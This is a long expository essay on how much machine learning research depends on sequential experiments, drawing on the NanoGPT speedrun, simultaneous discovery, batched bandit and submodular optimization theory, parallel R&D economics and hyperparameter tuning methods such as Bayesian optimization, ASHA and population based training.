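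Training took about four minutes at the time, so four runs in a row would have taken about 16 minutes. Most of those 13 days must have gone into things like thinking, coding, sleeping and trying versions that failed. The ledger doesn't list the failed versions, and METR counts this omission among the ledger's main weaknesses as evidence.

### One record from the inside

The ledger omits some of the work described in the account of the May 2026 submission. The team of three tried a couple of dozen ideas, most of which made training worse. They first ran each idea once, which eliminated about a third. They then ran each remaining idea about eight times, because the loss varies by about 0.0014 between identical runs, too much for a single run to reveal a small gain. Each idea that passed the first round therefore took at least two rounds of experiments.

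The winning idea removes redundant information from attention layers. Part of what an attention layer adds to the model's running description of a word comes from the word itself, so the description already contains it. The team first subtracted all of this part in three layers, and the loss was 3.28155, just above the limit.

They then let the model learn how much to subtract in each attention head, one of the attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel, and the loss improved slightly. The learned amounts were small in one of the three layers, so they tried removing the correction from that layer, which didn't help. Next they applied the correction to six layers, which lowered the loss enough for them to cut 30 of the 1,440 updates and still meet the target. Without the correction, the same cut had missed the target.

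These steps form a chain of about five experiments, and most of the links are of the "where to look" kind. Speculative branching could have replaced the chain with one round of parallel runs, but only if someone had thought of both ways of subtracting at the start. The team thought of the learned version only after the simple one had narrowly failed. Two ways of subtracting, three sets of layers and two run lengths make 12 combinations. Ten runs of each, at 80 seconds a run, would take under three hours on one machine, or 80 seconds on 120 machines.

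### Could the improvements have come in another order?

The speedrun code provides some evidence that the order in which ideas are tried affects which ones work. djdumpling argues that a replacement for an existing component has to beat a version that others have tuned for months, while an addition only has to be better than nothing. If so, the first of two rival techniques has an advantage, and the second may look useless even if it would have set a record without the first.

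In one experiment, the team let the model learn how sharply each head should focus its attention. Within 200 updates, training had returned every setting to about its starting value. The recipe already included two adjustments that did the same job, and the experiment might have succeeded on an earlier version without them.

Earlier improvements can also close off options. Several optimizers the team tried maintain slow running averages that need more than 1,500 updates to become useful, but the whole run now has only about 1,440. An early version of the speedrun had 5,100, so these optimizers might have worked then. The team also tried replacing normalization with a simpler function called Dynamic Tanh, and training broke down at every starting value they tested. Removing normalization is evidently harder in this recipe than in Bobby He's experiments.

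A second contest, in which only the optimizer and related settings may change, provides a more direct test. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) describes how two AI agents combined improvements from many sources, then removed the components one at a time and retested the rest (leave-one-out pruning). In the most thorough round, removing harmful components and readjusting some settings saved about 20 of roughly 2,950 updates. So a list of successive improvements can include some that later ones made useless or harmful.

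These tests remove a component from the finished recipe, so they don't show whether researchers would have found the remaining components without it. A more complete test would add the improvements in random orders, retuning each time, and record how often each one helped at each position. Twenty improvements can be added in about 2.4 quintillion orders, so researchers could test only a sample.

### How much compute did past advances need?

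If many advances had to wait for better hardware, their order partly reflects the falling price of computation. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) cataloged 36 pretraining innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he estimated how much computation its developers used and how fast their hardware was. Among the innovations that took significant resources, these requirements doubled every year.

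Even so, half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under strict limits, such as the total computation used to train GPT-2 or a machine with eight H100 GPUs, the same hardware as in the speedrun. Since GPT-2 dates from 2019, the first limit suggests that about half of the innovations did not need to wait for more compute than a leading lab had that year. The other half may not have needed to wait either, because developers often use more compute than an idea requires. But a technique that takes little compute to test may solve a problem that only appears in large models, in which case the large model had to come first.

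Jack Sanderson and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) by training small GPT-style models with and without several innovations. They measured how much extra compute a model without the innovations would need to match one with them. Techniques they classed as compute-independent, such as layer normalization and a newer way of encoding word order, together gave gains equivalent to up to 3.5 times as much compute. Techniques they classed as compute-dependent made the smallest models worse and made little difference to larger ones, so a researcher with little hardware would have rejected them.

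The switch to the transformer may be an example. Hans Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023 (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and found that the combined efficiency gain from these innovations was less than tenfold. Other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold.

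They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older, recurrent type of network, at increasing sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Including this effect, they could account for a gain of about 6,930 times, most of it from the switch to transformers. This partly supports the idea that the transformer's place in the order of advances was no accident. Someone who had built one on much weaker hardware might have seen only a modest improvement and moved on.

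METR draws a similar lesson for the speedrun. Muon may also help large models, and the developers of some, such as Kimi K2, have adopted it. But tricks that help only small models probably won't carry over.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They note that such progress has historically depended on growing compute. METR cites a similar estimate by Parker Whitfill, one of Cunningham's coauthors, and a lower one by Gundlach, in which the cost fell by a factor of about 75. Whitfill's figure is higher partly because it also counts software that makes the same chips run faster. If ideas and hardware advanced together, these estimates don't show how far ideas would have advanced without more compute.

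### Simultaneous discoveries

When two teams make the same discovery independently, neither needed the other's result, even if one published first. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the theory of natural selection. They argued that inventions become nearly inevitable once their ingredients exist. In 1961, Robert Merton reported on 264 cases that he had studied with Elinor Barber, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four.

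The historian Derek de Solla Price offered a simpler explanation in 1963. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples at random. About 368 apples would be grabbed by no one, 368 by one person, 184 by two, 61 by three and 15 by four. The last three numbers are close to Merton's 179, 51 and 17. Simultaneous discoveries may only show that many people were reaching for discoveries that were ready to be made. In Price's example, over a third of the ripe apples stay on the tree, so a discovery can be ready to be made without being inevitable.

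Machine learning has many cases of separate groups reaching similar results within months of each other. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling published the variational autoencoder, a method for training models that generate data, in December 2013. Danilo Rezende and colleagues published essentially the same method the next month. Rupesh Srivastava and colleagues published highway networks seven months before Microsoft's paper on residual networks. The two designs are similar, but highway networks control the extra connections with learned gates. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both released reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning.

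These coincidences would be surprising if the discoveries could have come at any time. If two teams were each equally likely to make a discovery in any month of a decade, they would publish within a month of each other less than 2% of the time. The pairs are easier to explain if something had recently made the discovery possible or attractive, as o1 did four months before the two Chinese models. However, among thousands of ideas, some pairs will coincide by chance, and people remember those.

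Simultaneous discovery therefore gives mixed evidence about the length of the chain of dependent advances. It suggests that some advances did need earlier ones. It also suggests that researchers quickly pursue an advance once it becomes possible, often in more than one group, so adding more researchers at that point would not shorten the chain by much.

### Ideas that lay unused

Other ideas waited for years after researchers could have used them, and their history suggests a different conclusion.

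Yann LeCun and colleagues trained convolutional networks to read handwritten digits in 1989, but the approach took over image recognition only after 2012. That year, Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues trained such a network on 1.2 million images in five to six days on two GPUs. Neither the chips nor the labeled images existed in 1989, so the delay seems to have come from waiting for hardware and data.

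There was less need to wait for diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the basic method in 2015, but it drew little attention until Jonathan Ho and colleagues used it to produce high-quality images in 2020. Ho's team trained their smallest image model in under 11 hours on one machine with eight chips. A well-funded lab could have afforded something similar much earlier, so the delay probably had more to do with the lack of a convincing result than with the cost of computing.

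To keep its updates balanced, Muon uses an even older ingredient, a procedure for transforming matrices that Günther Schulz published in 1933. The obvious alternative would have been too slow. According to Jordan, the developers began experimenting with Schulz's procedure after Jeremy Bernstein sent them a draft paper that suggested it for another optimizer, Shampoo, which dates from 2018. Both main ingredients were available by 2018, six years before Muon. A large workforce that tried many combinations of old mathematics and new optimizers might have found Muon sooner.

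The speedrun's 62nd record also combined a 2017 technique for storing word information compactly with recent work by DeepSeek.

### Why a sequence does not prove that the order was necessary

Authors cite earlier work for many reasons, so a chain of citations can be longer than the chain of experiments that each had to wait for the one before. They may want to give credit, compare results or describe the field, or they may have used one of several components that would have worked equally well. The original transformer used layer normalization, for example, and many later language models use a simpler variant of it.

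Dates can also make one advance seem to depend on another when it didn't. One of the agents in Prime Intellect's experiment tested an optimizer called NorMuon, then tested MuonEq about 74 hours later. The two are nearly the same idea: NorMuon rescales the numbers after a certain calculation, and MuonEq rescales them before it. The agent could have tested both on the first day, but someone who saw only the log might conclude that it needed what it learned from NorMuon to get to MuonEq.

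Counting records can also give the wrong number of links. The forum post *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists ten machine learning changes and six engineering changes, and estimates that they saved about 19 and 9 seconds respectively. Some changes shared a code submission, and one submission contributed to three of them, so a single record can contain several changes, which may or may not have depended on one another.

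A history of published successes can therefore overstate how many steps had to happen in sequence, because it counts some that could have happened at the same time. It can also understate the number by leaving out failed runs that helped researchers decide what to try next. In the speedrun, the longest chain of dependent steps visible in the first 21 records has about four or five steps, and an account of the work behind a single later record contains about as many.

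A better test would give researchers an old version of the code and see whether they could find the later improvements without the steps in between. METR proposes a similar test, in which AI agents start from a chosen point in the speedrun's history and compete against the human effort that followed. But the agents may have read about the later records, or the papers behind them, during training.

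## What is lost when experiments are chosen before earlier results are in?

We can't tell from the historical record how much time researchers would have saved by starting follow-up experiments before the earlier results arrived. It is easier to work out how much extra computation this would have taken, which ranges from almost none to more than anyone could buy, depending on how the experiments relate to one another.

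### Covering every outcome

Suppose each experiment either succeeds or fails, and the best next experiment depends on which. A lab that wants to finish ten such experiments in the time of one must simultaneously start the first, both possible second ones, all four possible third ones and so on, up to the 512 possible tenth ones. That is 1,023 runs, and the lab would have needed only ten of them if it had waited for each result.

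Each further level doubles the number of possible experiments, so p parallel slots cover about log₂(p + 1) levels in one round. The table applies this to a chain of 40 experiments.

| Parallel slots | Levels covered per round | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 |
| 3 | 2 | 20 |
| 31 | 5 | 8 |
| 1,023 | 10 | 4 |
| 1,048,575 | 20 | 2 |

At the start, two extra slots halve the time, but going from four rounds to two takes more than a million extra slots. The number of runs needed also depends on how many next steps a result could lead to. With ten possible next steps instead of two, covering ten levels would take about 1.1 billion runs.

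Speculative branching needs far fewer runs when the lab can predict the results. If it is 90% sure of each outcome, it can run only the follow-ups to the likely ones. The first run is always useful, the second is useful 90% of the time, the third 81% and so on, so ten runs advance the chain by 6.5 experiments on average. If each guess had only a 50% chance of being right, ten runs would advance it by about two.

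Most new ideas in machine learning fail, so a lab that tests ten ideas at once against the same baseline is in effect making a fairly safe guess that each one will fail. Its results up to and including the first success are the same as if it had tested the ideas in sequence. Only the later ideas might need another test on the improved version.

### Searching for a threshold

The same trade-off appears when a lab looks for the learning rate above which training breaks down. Suppose this limit could be any of 1,048,576 closely spaced values. A lab that runs one test at a time, always in the middle of the remaining range, halves the possibilities each time and finds the limit in 20 rounds.

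With 1,023 tests per round, the lab can space the first batch evenly across the range, which leaves 1,024 possibilities. A second batch of 1,023 then finds the limit. This saves 18 rounds but takes 2,046 runs instead of 20. The first batch tests exactly the values that ten successive halvings might have tested, so this is speculative branching again. A compromise is 31 tests per round, which takes four rounds and 124 runs. Finding the limit in a single round would take over a million runs.

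### Changes that add up

Suppose a lab has 20 changes to a training recipe to test, and each one helps or hurts by a fixed amount regardless of the others. Testing them one at a time then has no advantage. The lab can run the baseline and 20 versions with one change each, all at once, and keep every change that helped. This takes 21 runs and has a serial depth of one, or two if the lab also checks the combined recipe. A lab that tested and adopted one change at a time would reach the same recipe after 20 rounds.

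Factorial designs, which vary several things at once, get more information from each run. Three changes that can each be on or off make eight combinations. To measure the effect of the first change, the lab compares the average of the four runs that include it with the average of the four that don't. The other two changes are on equally often in both groups, so their effects cancel out. All eight runs therefore help measure all three changes. Testing one change at a time would take 16 runs for the same precision, four of the baseline and four of each change.

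Twenty changes can be combined in more than a million ways, but if their effects add up, testing a few well-chosen combinations is enough to measure each effect. In 1946, the statisticians Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published designs that can measure up to 23 changes in 24 runs. Such designs suit machine learning because the results of identical runs often differ by more than the gain from a small improvement. At least one AI research agent has switched to factorial grids.

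### When changes interact

Two changes interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. They may fix the same fault, so that each saves 3% of the training time alone and the two together also save 3%. Or one may work only with the other. For example, in Li, Wang and colleagues' math training, doubling the batch worked only with a higher learning rate.

A lab can still look for interactions in a single round if it has enough slots. Twenty changes make 190 pairs, so testing the baseline, each single change and every pair takes 211 runs. Testing every group of three adds another 1,140. Smaller designs need fewer runs but don't fully separate the effects. In a 24-run design, what looks like the effect of one change may partly be an interaction between two others. The usual remedy is a second round to separate these effects, which adds a sequential step. If only a few changes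 interact, two or three rounds may still replace 20.

In engineering, how much design choices interact depends on the structure of the product. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999) gives the example of a door with three candidate parts for closing it and two for locking it. Five tests are enough if the two functions are independent, but the designer has to test all six combinations if they share parts.

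The difference grows quickly with the number of parts. Loch and colleagues also repeat the economist Herbert Simon's example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings, which gives 10²⁰ combinations. If the safe is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, a thief needs only about 500 tries. With 100 identical faulty safes, the thief could finish in one round by setting every dial on the first safe to 0, every dial on the second to 1, and so on, and noting which dials click.

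Trying combinations one at a time would hardly help a thief open a safe that does not click, because a wrong combination reveals nothing about the others. At best, the thief can stop on success, which halves the average number of tries. Working in sequence helps most when each result shows which way to go next, as in the children's game where players call out "warmer". Loch and colleagues suggest that this is why well-understood engineering problems tend to have more sequential test plans than early drug discovery.

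### How many rounds different problems need

Computer scientists have proved how many rounds some kinds of search need when each round can contain a very large number of tests. They usually let that number grow polynomially, as a fixed power of the problem's size, but not exponentially.

Choosing among known options takes very few rounds. The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, in which a player has T turns and on each turn picks one of several options with unknown average payoffs. Regret is the total payoff the player loses by not picking the best option every time. In a clinical trial, the options are treatments and the turns are patients.

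*Batched Bandit Problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) studies trials of two treatments in which patients join in batches and doctors see results only between batches. Its method gives both treatments equally often until one is clearly better, then gives only that one. If neither is clearly better by the last batch, it uses the one that has done better so far. With T patients in M batches, the worst-case regret grows as T to the power 1/(2 − 2^(1−M)). The table shows what this means for a million patients, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

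| Batches | Growth of worst-case regret | With T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 3 | T^(4/7) | about 2,700 |
| 4 | T^(8/15) | about 1,600 |
| 5 | T^(16/31) | about 1,250 |
| One per patient | T^(1/2) | 1,000 |

The batches have to grow quickly. With three batches, the first has about 2,700 patients and the second ends after about 140,000 in total. A small first batch is enough to reveal a large difference between treatments, and a small difference does little harm before it is detected.

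In simulations with 10,000 to 40,000 patients and normally distributed payoffs, five batches did better than a standard method that used about 50, though the standard method usually did better in other settings. Perchet and colleagues calculate that if each result takes six months, a study using their batches would take a year and a half, while one using the standard method could take 28 years.

*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to any number of options and proved that choosing batch sizes as results come in is hardly better than fixing them in advance. In its simulations with three options and 50,000 turns, four batches performed nearly as well as adapting after every turn.

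Under a stricter standard, a method must also do nearly as well as possible on easy problems, where one option is far ahead. Meeting this standard takes more batches, roughly in proportion to log T. With more batches than that, adapting after every turn would reduce the expected regret by at most a constant factor, according to *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019).

These theorems assume that the player knows all the options at the start and that each option's average payoff never changes. They also count losses during the trial, which matter for patients but less for a lab that only wants to know which method is best. With free compute, such a lab could test every option thoroughly in a single round.

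Some problems only look sequential. Suppose a lab wants to choose 50 datasets from 10,000, and each adds less the more the lab already has, because their contents overlap. Mathematicians call a measure of value with such diminishing returns submodular. The obvious method, called greedy, adds the best dataset, measures how much each of the others would now add, adds the best of those, and repeats this for 50 rounds. It always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value, and no method that uses a polynomial number of measurements can guarantee more.

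Researchers had studied such problems for over forty years before anyone could guarantee a fixed share of the best value in far fewer rounds than there were items. Eric Balkanski and Yaron Singer then found a way to guarantee about a third of the best value in a number of rounds proportional to log n, where n is the number of items, and showed that no method could do it in many fewer rounds. Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2018) raised the guarantee to just under 63% in *An Exponential Speedup in Parallel Running Time for Submodular Maximization*.

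Their algorithm measures how much value each item adds to random groups of the others and discards the items that add little. Once a random group of the remaining items is valuable enough, it selects the whole group at once. Multiplying the number of items by a thousand then increases the number of rounds by only a fixed amount, whereas the greedy method could need a thousand times as many rounds. In this case, the problem did not require the greedy method's long sequence of steps.

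The speedup has limits. Li and Liu (2020) proved in *A Polynomial Lower Bound on Adaptive Complexity of Submodular Maximization* that the number of rounds must grow much faster as the guarantee approaches the full 63%. Minimizing a submodular function is harder to do in parallel than maximizing one. Chakrabarty, Chen and Khanna (2021) showed in *A Polynomial Lower Bound on the Number of Rounds* that minimization takes at least about N^(1/3) rounds for N items, even with a polynomial number of measurements in each round. For a million items, that is about 100 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

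In some convex optimization problems, parallel tests barely help. The task is to find the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface by measuring its height at chosen points. Balkanski and Singer (2018), in *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization*, considered surfaces with sharp creases in n dimensions. They showed that, in the worst case, the error after r rounds is at least about GD/(2√(r + 1)), where G is the maximum steepness and D is the width of the search area. The bound is the same whether each round has one test or a number polynomial in n, as long as r is well below n^(1/3). Under these conditions, reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

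The proof uses a surface that slopes down in several hidden directions. Measurements reveal each direction only after the searcher has found the one before it. In thousands of dimensions, a random guess almost certainly misses the next direction. The number of possible directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so speculative branching cannot cover them either.

Balkanski and Singer note that Arkadi Nemirovski proved a similar result in 1994, and *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018) proves such bounds for a wider range of problems. But these bounds are for worst cases that mathematicians design to be hard. Parallel work does help when there are few dimensions or when the surface is a sum of many parts that chips can measure separately, as with a language model's error over a batch of examples.

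### When waiting is worth it

In the theorems, extra rounds carry a large penalty and extra tests almost none, but a real lab has to limit both. The economist Richard Nelson studied this trade-off for the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he argued that parallel projects are most worthwhile early in development, when nobody is sure which design is best and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system.

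In 1961, Nelson gave a numerical example, which Scherer (2011) retells and extends in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. A prototype of a new fighter aircraft costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and takes another $100 million and 50 months. Scherer added the option of building up to three prototypes in sequence and stopping at the first good one. The last column adds $1 million for each month of development, following Nelson.

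| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Up to three in sequence | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Two prototypes are faster and cheaper than one, because the second often saves the lab from finishing a poor design. Building in sequence costs the least but takes the longest. Of these four strategies, it would be the best only if a month's delay cost less than about $0.5 million.

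Scherer also looked at projects that pursue many approaches, each with a 1% chance of success. Spreading the attempts over two periods was much more profitable than making them all at once, even though he assumed nobody learned anything from a failure. The gain came only from canceling later attempts after a success. Spreading them over three or four periods added little more profit.

In earlier work, he had calculated how to reach a 95% chance of success within six periods with the fewest attempts on average, when each attempt has a 5% chance. The best plan is to make 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 attempts, stopping after the first period with a success. This takes about 23 attempts on average, compared with 19 for a lab that makes them one at a time and 60 for one that makes them all at once. Spreading the attempts over six periods therefore saves most of the attempts that making them one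 at a time would save.

Loch and colleagues worked out the best number of rounds of testing when exactly one of N candidates is right and each test shows whether a particular candidate is the right one. The number grows roughly as the square root of 2Nc/d, where c is the cost of a test and d is the cost of waiting for one round. It is therefore better to use more rounds when tests are expensive and fewer when they are slow.

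Suppose a training run keeps crashing, and there are 60 equally likely causes. Each test costs $1,000 and each round of delay costs $10,000. Testing everything at once costs $70,000, while testing one cause at a time costs $335,500 on average. The best plan has three rounds of 30, 20 and 10 tests and costs about $58,300 on average. These rounds shrink because the lab pays for each round of delay, whereas Scherer's grow because that lab only had to meet a deadline.

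It is less clear how unreliable tests affect the choice between parallel and sequential testing. The 1999 draft of Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (2001) concludes that they make parallel testing more attractive, but the abstract of the published version says they make it less attractive.

### What decides the case in machine learning

Machine learning research contains problems of all these kinds. Choosing among ten known optimizers is close to a bandit problem, and a few rounds should be enough. Combining small, unrelated improvements is close to the additive case, though the speedrun recipes show that improvements often overlap. Some faults appear only after another is fixed, and fixing these is more like the locked boxes.

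A lab can cover many branches at once if each run takes minutes on one machine. If a single run fills most of the lab's hardware for three months, the lab can't run other branches alongside it, and researchers have to explore them with small proxy experiments instead.

Speculative branching also works only when the earlier result is needed just to choose the next experiment. If the next experiment needs something the earlier one produces, such as a pretrained model, the lab has to wait or practice on an older model, and the lessons may not carry over.

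The hardest branches to cover are those that nobody could have listed in advance. An experiment can suggest an idea that nobody had before seeing the result, as the narrow failure did for the speedrun team. The bandit and submodular theorems don't account for this because they assume a complete list of options, and neither does the binary tree, which assumes that the lab knows the right follow-up to each outcome.

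Suppose a lab has unlimited slots, and the right follow-up to each result is on its list with probability s. In a long chain, each round then completes an average of 1/(1 − s) experiments before reaching a follow-up that isn't on the list. The chain of 40 would take about 20 rounds if s were 50%, about nine if it were 80% and about three if it were 95%. More slots would not change these numbers, but researchers who could think of more follow-ups in advance would raise s. In hyperparameter tuning, s is close to 100%, because the lab knows every possible setting before it starts.

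## What does hyperparameter tuning show about learning between runs?

Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training starts, such as the learning rate, batch size and number of layers. To tune them, researchers train the model with different settings and keep the best version. A lab can run these trials one at a time, in rounds or all at once. Comparing the best scores from each approach shows how much the lab gains by waiting for results before choosing the next settings. Researchers have run many such comparisons, so tuning gives the clearest measurements of how much learning between runs helps.

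### Grid search and random search

Grid search tries every combination of a few values for each setting. Random search draws each value at random from a range. Neither uses the results of earlier trials, so with enough machines both finish in one round.

*Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) compared random search with grid search on eight image classification tasks. Another team had already tuned seven settings of small neural networks on these tasks, using grids of about 100 trials on average. Random search did as well or better with eight trials.

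Only one to four of the seven settings made much difference, and which ones mattered depended on the task. If a lab tunes two settings and only one matters, a three-by-three grid tests just three values of that setting, while nine random trials test nine.

Random search is good at finding decent settings but slow at finding the very best. If 1% of all combinations are good enough, T random trials have a 1 − 0.99^T chance of hitting at least one. Reaching a 95% chance takes 299 trials, however many hyperparameters there are. If only 0.1% are good enough, it takes 2,995.

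Bergstra and Bengio also compared random search with experts who had tuned deep belief networks (an older type of neural network) with up to 32 settings. The experts tried a few combinations, looked for a trend and chose the next ones accordingly, using 41 trials per task on average. The best model from 128 random trials was worse than the experts' on three tasks, about as good on four and better on one. So about three random trials per expert trial were enough to match or beat the experts on five of the eight tasks. The experts also had the advantage of carrying lessons from one task to the next.

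### How a Bayesian optimizer picks its next trial

People traditionally tuned hyperparameters themselves because they can be very efficient when there is time for only a few trials, according to *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*. Bayesian optimization automates learning from earlier results. A statistical model called the surrogate uses the results so far to predict the score of every untried combination of hyperparameters and the uncertainty of each prediction. A formula called the acquisition function then rates how useful each possible trial would be, and the optimizer runs the one with the highest rating.

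Suppose the lowest error so far is 10%. The surrogate predicts 9.8% for combination A, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 10.5% for combination B, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A common acquisition function, expected improvement, averages the reduction in error over all possible outcomes and counts a worse result as zero. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the expected improvement is 0.20 points for A and 0.57 for B. The optimizer therefore tries B, which will probably have an error above 10% but could have a much lower one. The result makes the surrogate more certain about combinations similar to B, which affects the next choice.

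### How many random trials is an adaptive trial worth?

*Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 contest that measured this directly. In the contest, 65 teams submitted tuning programs, which the organizers ran on 60 hidden problems. Each problem was to tune a standard model, such as a decision tree, on a particular dataset.

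Each program had 16 rounds of eight trials, or 128 trials. A score of 0 meant a program did no better on average than a single random guess, and 100 meant it always found the best known settings. The organizers also ran 32,768 random trials on each problem to see how many were needed to match each program. The table shows the winner and several free software packages with their default settings.

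| Tuner | Score | Random trials for the same score | Random trials per adaptive trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning team (Huawei Noah's Ark Lab) | 93.5 | 15,512 | 121 |
| TuRBO | 88.9 | 2,756 | 21.5 |
| Scikit-Optimize | 88.1 | 2,114 | 16.5 |
| Hyperopt | 82.4 | 477 | 3.7 |
| pycma | 78.7 | 220 | 1.7 |
| Random search | 75.8 | 128 | 1 |

On the same problems, an adaptive trial was thus worth anywhere from less than two random trials to 121, depending on how well the program learned. Small changes to a program could make a large difference. The runner-up, a team from NVIDIA, took half its trials from TuRBO and half from Scikit-Optimize, and each trial was worth 94 random ones, far more than with either package alone.

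A lab with enough machines could skip the 16 rounds and run all 15,512 random trials at once. It would finish in a sixteenth of the time if all trials took equally long, but it would need 1,939 times as many machines as the winner, which ran eight trials at a time.

Knowledge from earlier problems can replace some of this learning. The organizers first hid the names of the settings, then reran the programs with the names visible. Four teams whose programs could then start from settings that had worked on similar problems improved a lot.

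### Running a Bayesian optimizer in parallel

The contest does not show how much the programs lost by choosing eight trials at a time instead of one. One difficulty with parallel Bayesian optimization is that an optimizer with no new results would give every free machine the same trial. Some methods avoid this by choosing a whole batch jointly, but *Asynchronous ε-Greedy Bayesian Optimisation* (2020) points out that this requires a prohibitive amount of computation as batches grow. With 14 settings and 100 machines, the optimizer would have to choose 1,400 values together.

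Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2017) used a simpler method in *Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling*. For each trial, the optimizer draws one random guess, consistent with the results so far, at how scores depend on the settings, and tests the best combination under that guess. Because the guesses differ, the trials spread out without coordination.

The optimizer can work synchronously, waiting for every trial in a round to finish, or asynchronously, giving each machine a new trial as soon as it is free. An asynchronous optimizer with M machines chooses each new trial without the results of the M − 1 trials still running. Kandasamy and colleagues proved that, apart from constant factors, n trials spread over M machines do as well as n trials in sequence, provided the search starts with a set of exploratory trials somewhat larger than M.

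Waiting can waste much more machine time. Suppose trial lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, so a few trials take far longer than the rest. The slowest of 100 trials then takes 5.2 hours on average, and a lab that waits for it before starting the next round leaves its machines idle about 80% of the time.

The team also tuned an image classifier on four GPUs for two hours, with trials of 4 to 16 minutes, and repeated the experiment nine times.

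| Method | Trials in two hours | Accuracy of the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, asynchronous | 93–105 | 76.1% |
| Thompson sampling, synchronous | 56–68 | 77.2% |
| Thompson sampling, asynchronous | 80–88 | About 80% |

Learning in rounds did about as well as random search with roughly two-thirds as many trials. Learning without waiting did better than both.

### Stopping weak trials early

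A lab can also learn from results by stopping unpromising trials. In successive halving, it might train nine hyperparameter combinations for one pass through the data, the best three for three passes, and the best of those for nine. This takes 27 passes instead of the 81 needed to train all nine fully.

Stopping weak trials early can discard hyperparameter combinations that start slowly. In *Hyperband*, Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) therefore repeat the procedure with different starting budgets. They found that Hyperband could be more than ten times as fast as popular Bayesian optimizers. But it draws combinations at random, so it uses early results to decide which trials to continue but doesn't use them to choose new combinations. According to *BOHB* (2018), Hyperband's advantage over random search typically shrinks when the total budget is large.

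Successive halving also has to wait for the slowest trial at each stage. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) introduced ASHA, a method that removes this wait. ASHA promotes a trial as soon as it ranks in, say, the top third of those that have finished the same stage so far. If no trial qualifies, the free machine starts a new one with random hyperparameters. Among n trials, only about √n are promoted by mistake, or about 32 when n is 1,000.

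With nine machines, ASHA can finish the nine-combination example in 13/9 of the time one full run takes. The first stage takes a ninth of that run's time, the second takes a third, and the last takes the full time. If each trial can continue from a saved copy, the search takes no longer than one full run. The serial depth is still three, but the first two stages add no time because they are the opening parts of the final run.

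Li and colleagues measured how much time parallel machines saved on two image classification tasks. On the harder one, the tuning method ASHA took about 700 minutes to find good settings on one machine and under 25 minutes on 25 machines, with about the same total machine time. On the easier task, using 25 machines cut the time from nearly 400 minutes to just over 40, but took about 2.5 times the machine time. The easier search needed only a few hundred combinations of settings, and with 25 machines it already took about as long as training a single model.

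In a larger test, which tuned a language model on 500 machines, ASHA found good settings in about the time an average full run takes. This was three times as fast as Google's tuning service, Vizier, which ran without its early-stopping option.

Li and colleagues call Bayesian optimizers "inherently sequential" and expect them to do worse in parallel. This seems to contradict the theorem by Kandasamy's team, but both could be right, because the theorem holds only up to constant factors and requires exploratory trials first. With 500 machines and time for only one or two full runs on each, the search could end before the exploratory trials are finished.

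A lab can also fit in more rounds by spreading each trial over several GPUs. Li and colleagues estimated that one image model would take 24 days to train on a single GPU of the time, and that up to 16 GPUs could share the work at 75% efficiency or better. At 75%, 16 GPUs would take two days. In 24 days, a cluster of 128 GPUs could train 128 models in one round or 96 models in 12 rounds of eight. The 12 rounds would be better if an adaptive trial is worth more than 1.33 random ones. Eight of the nine packages in the 2020 contest exceeded that ratio, though on much smaller models.

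### Learning inside a single run

In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues trained a population of models at the same time with different settings. At regular intervals, weak models replace their weights and settings with those of stronger ones, then change the new settings slightly. The search makes many decisions in sequence but finishes in the time of one training run. It also finds a schedule of settings that change during training, rather than one fixed set.

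*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) reports that Population Based Training tends to beat random search but is greedy, which can hurt performance later in training. Good schedules written by hand often keep the learning rate high for much of the run, even though lowering it would bring quicker gains. Models with different architectures also can't copy one another's weights, so the method can't tune the number of layers. The method did worse than ASHA on one of Li and colleagues' two image tasks and about equally well on the other.

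### Language-model agents against classical tuners

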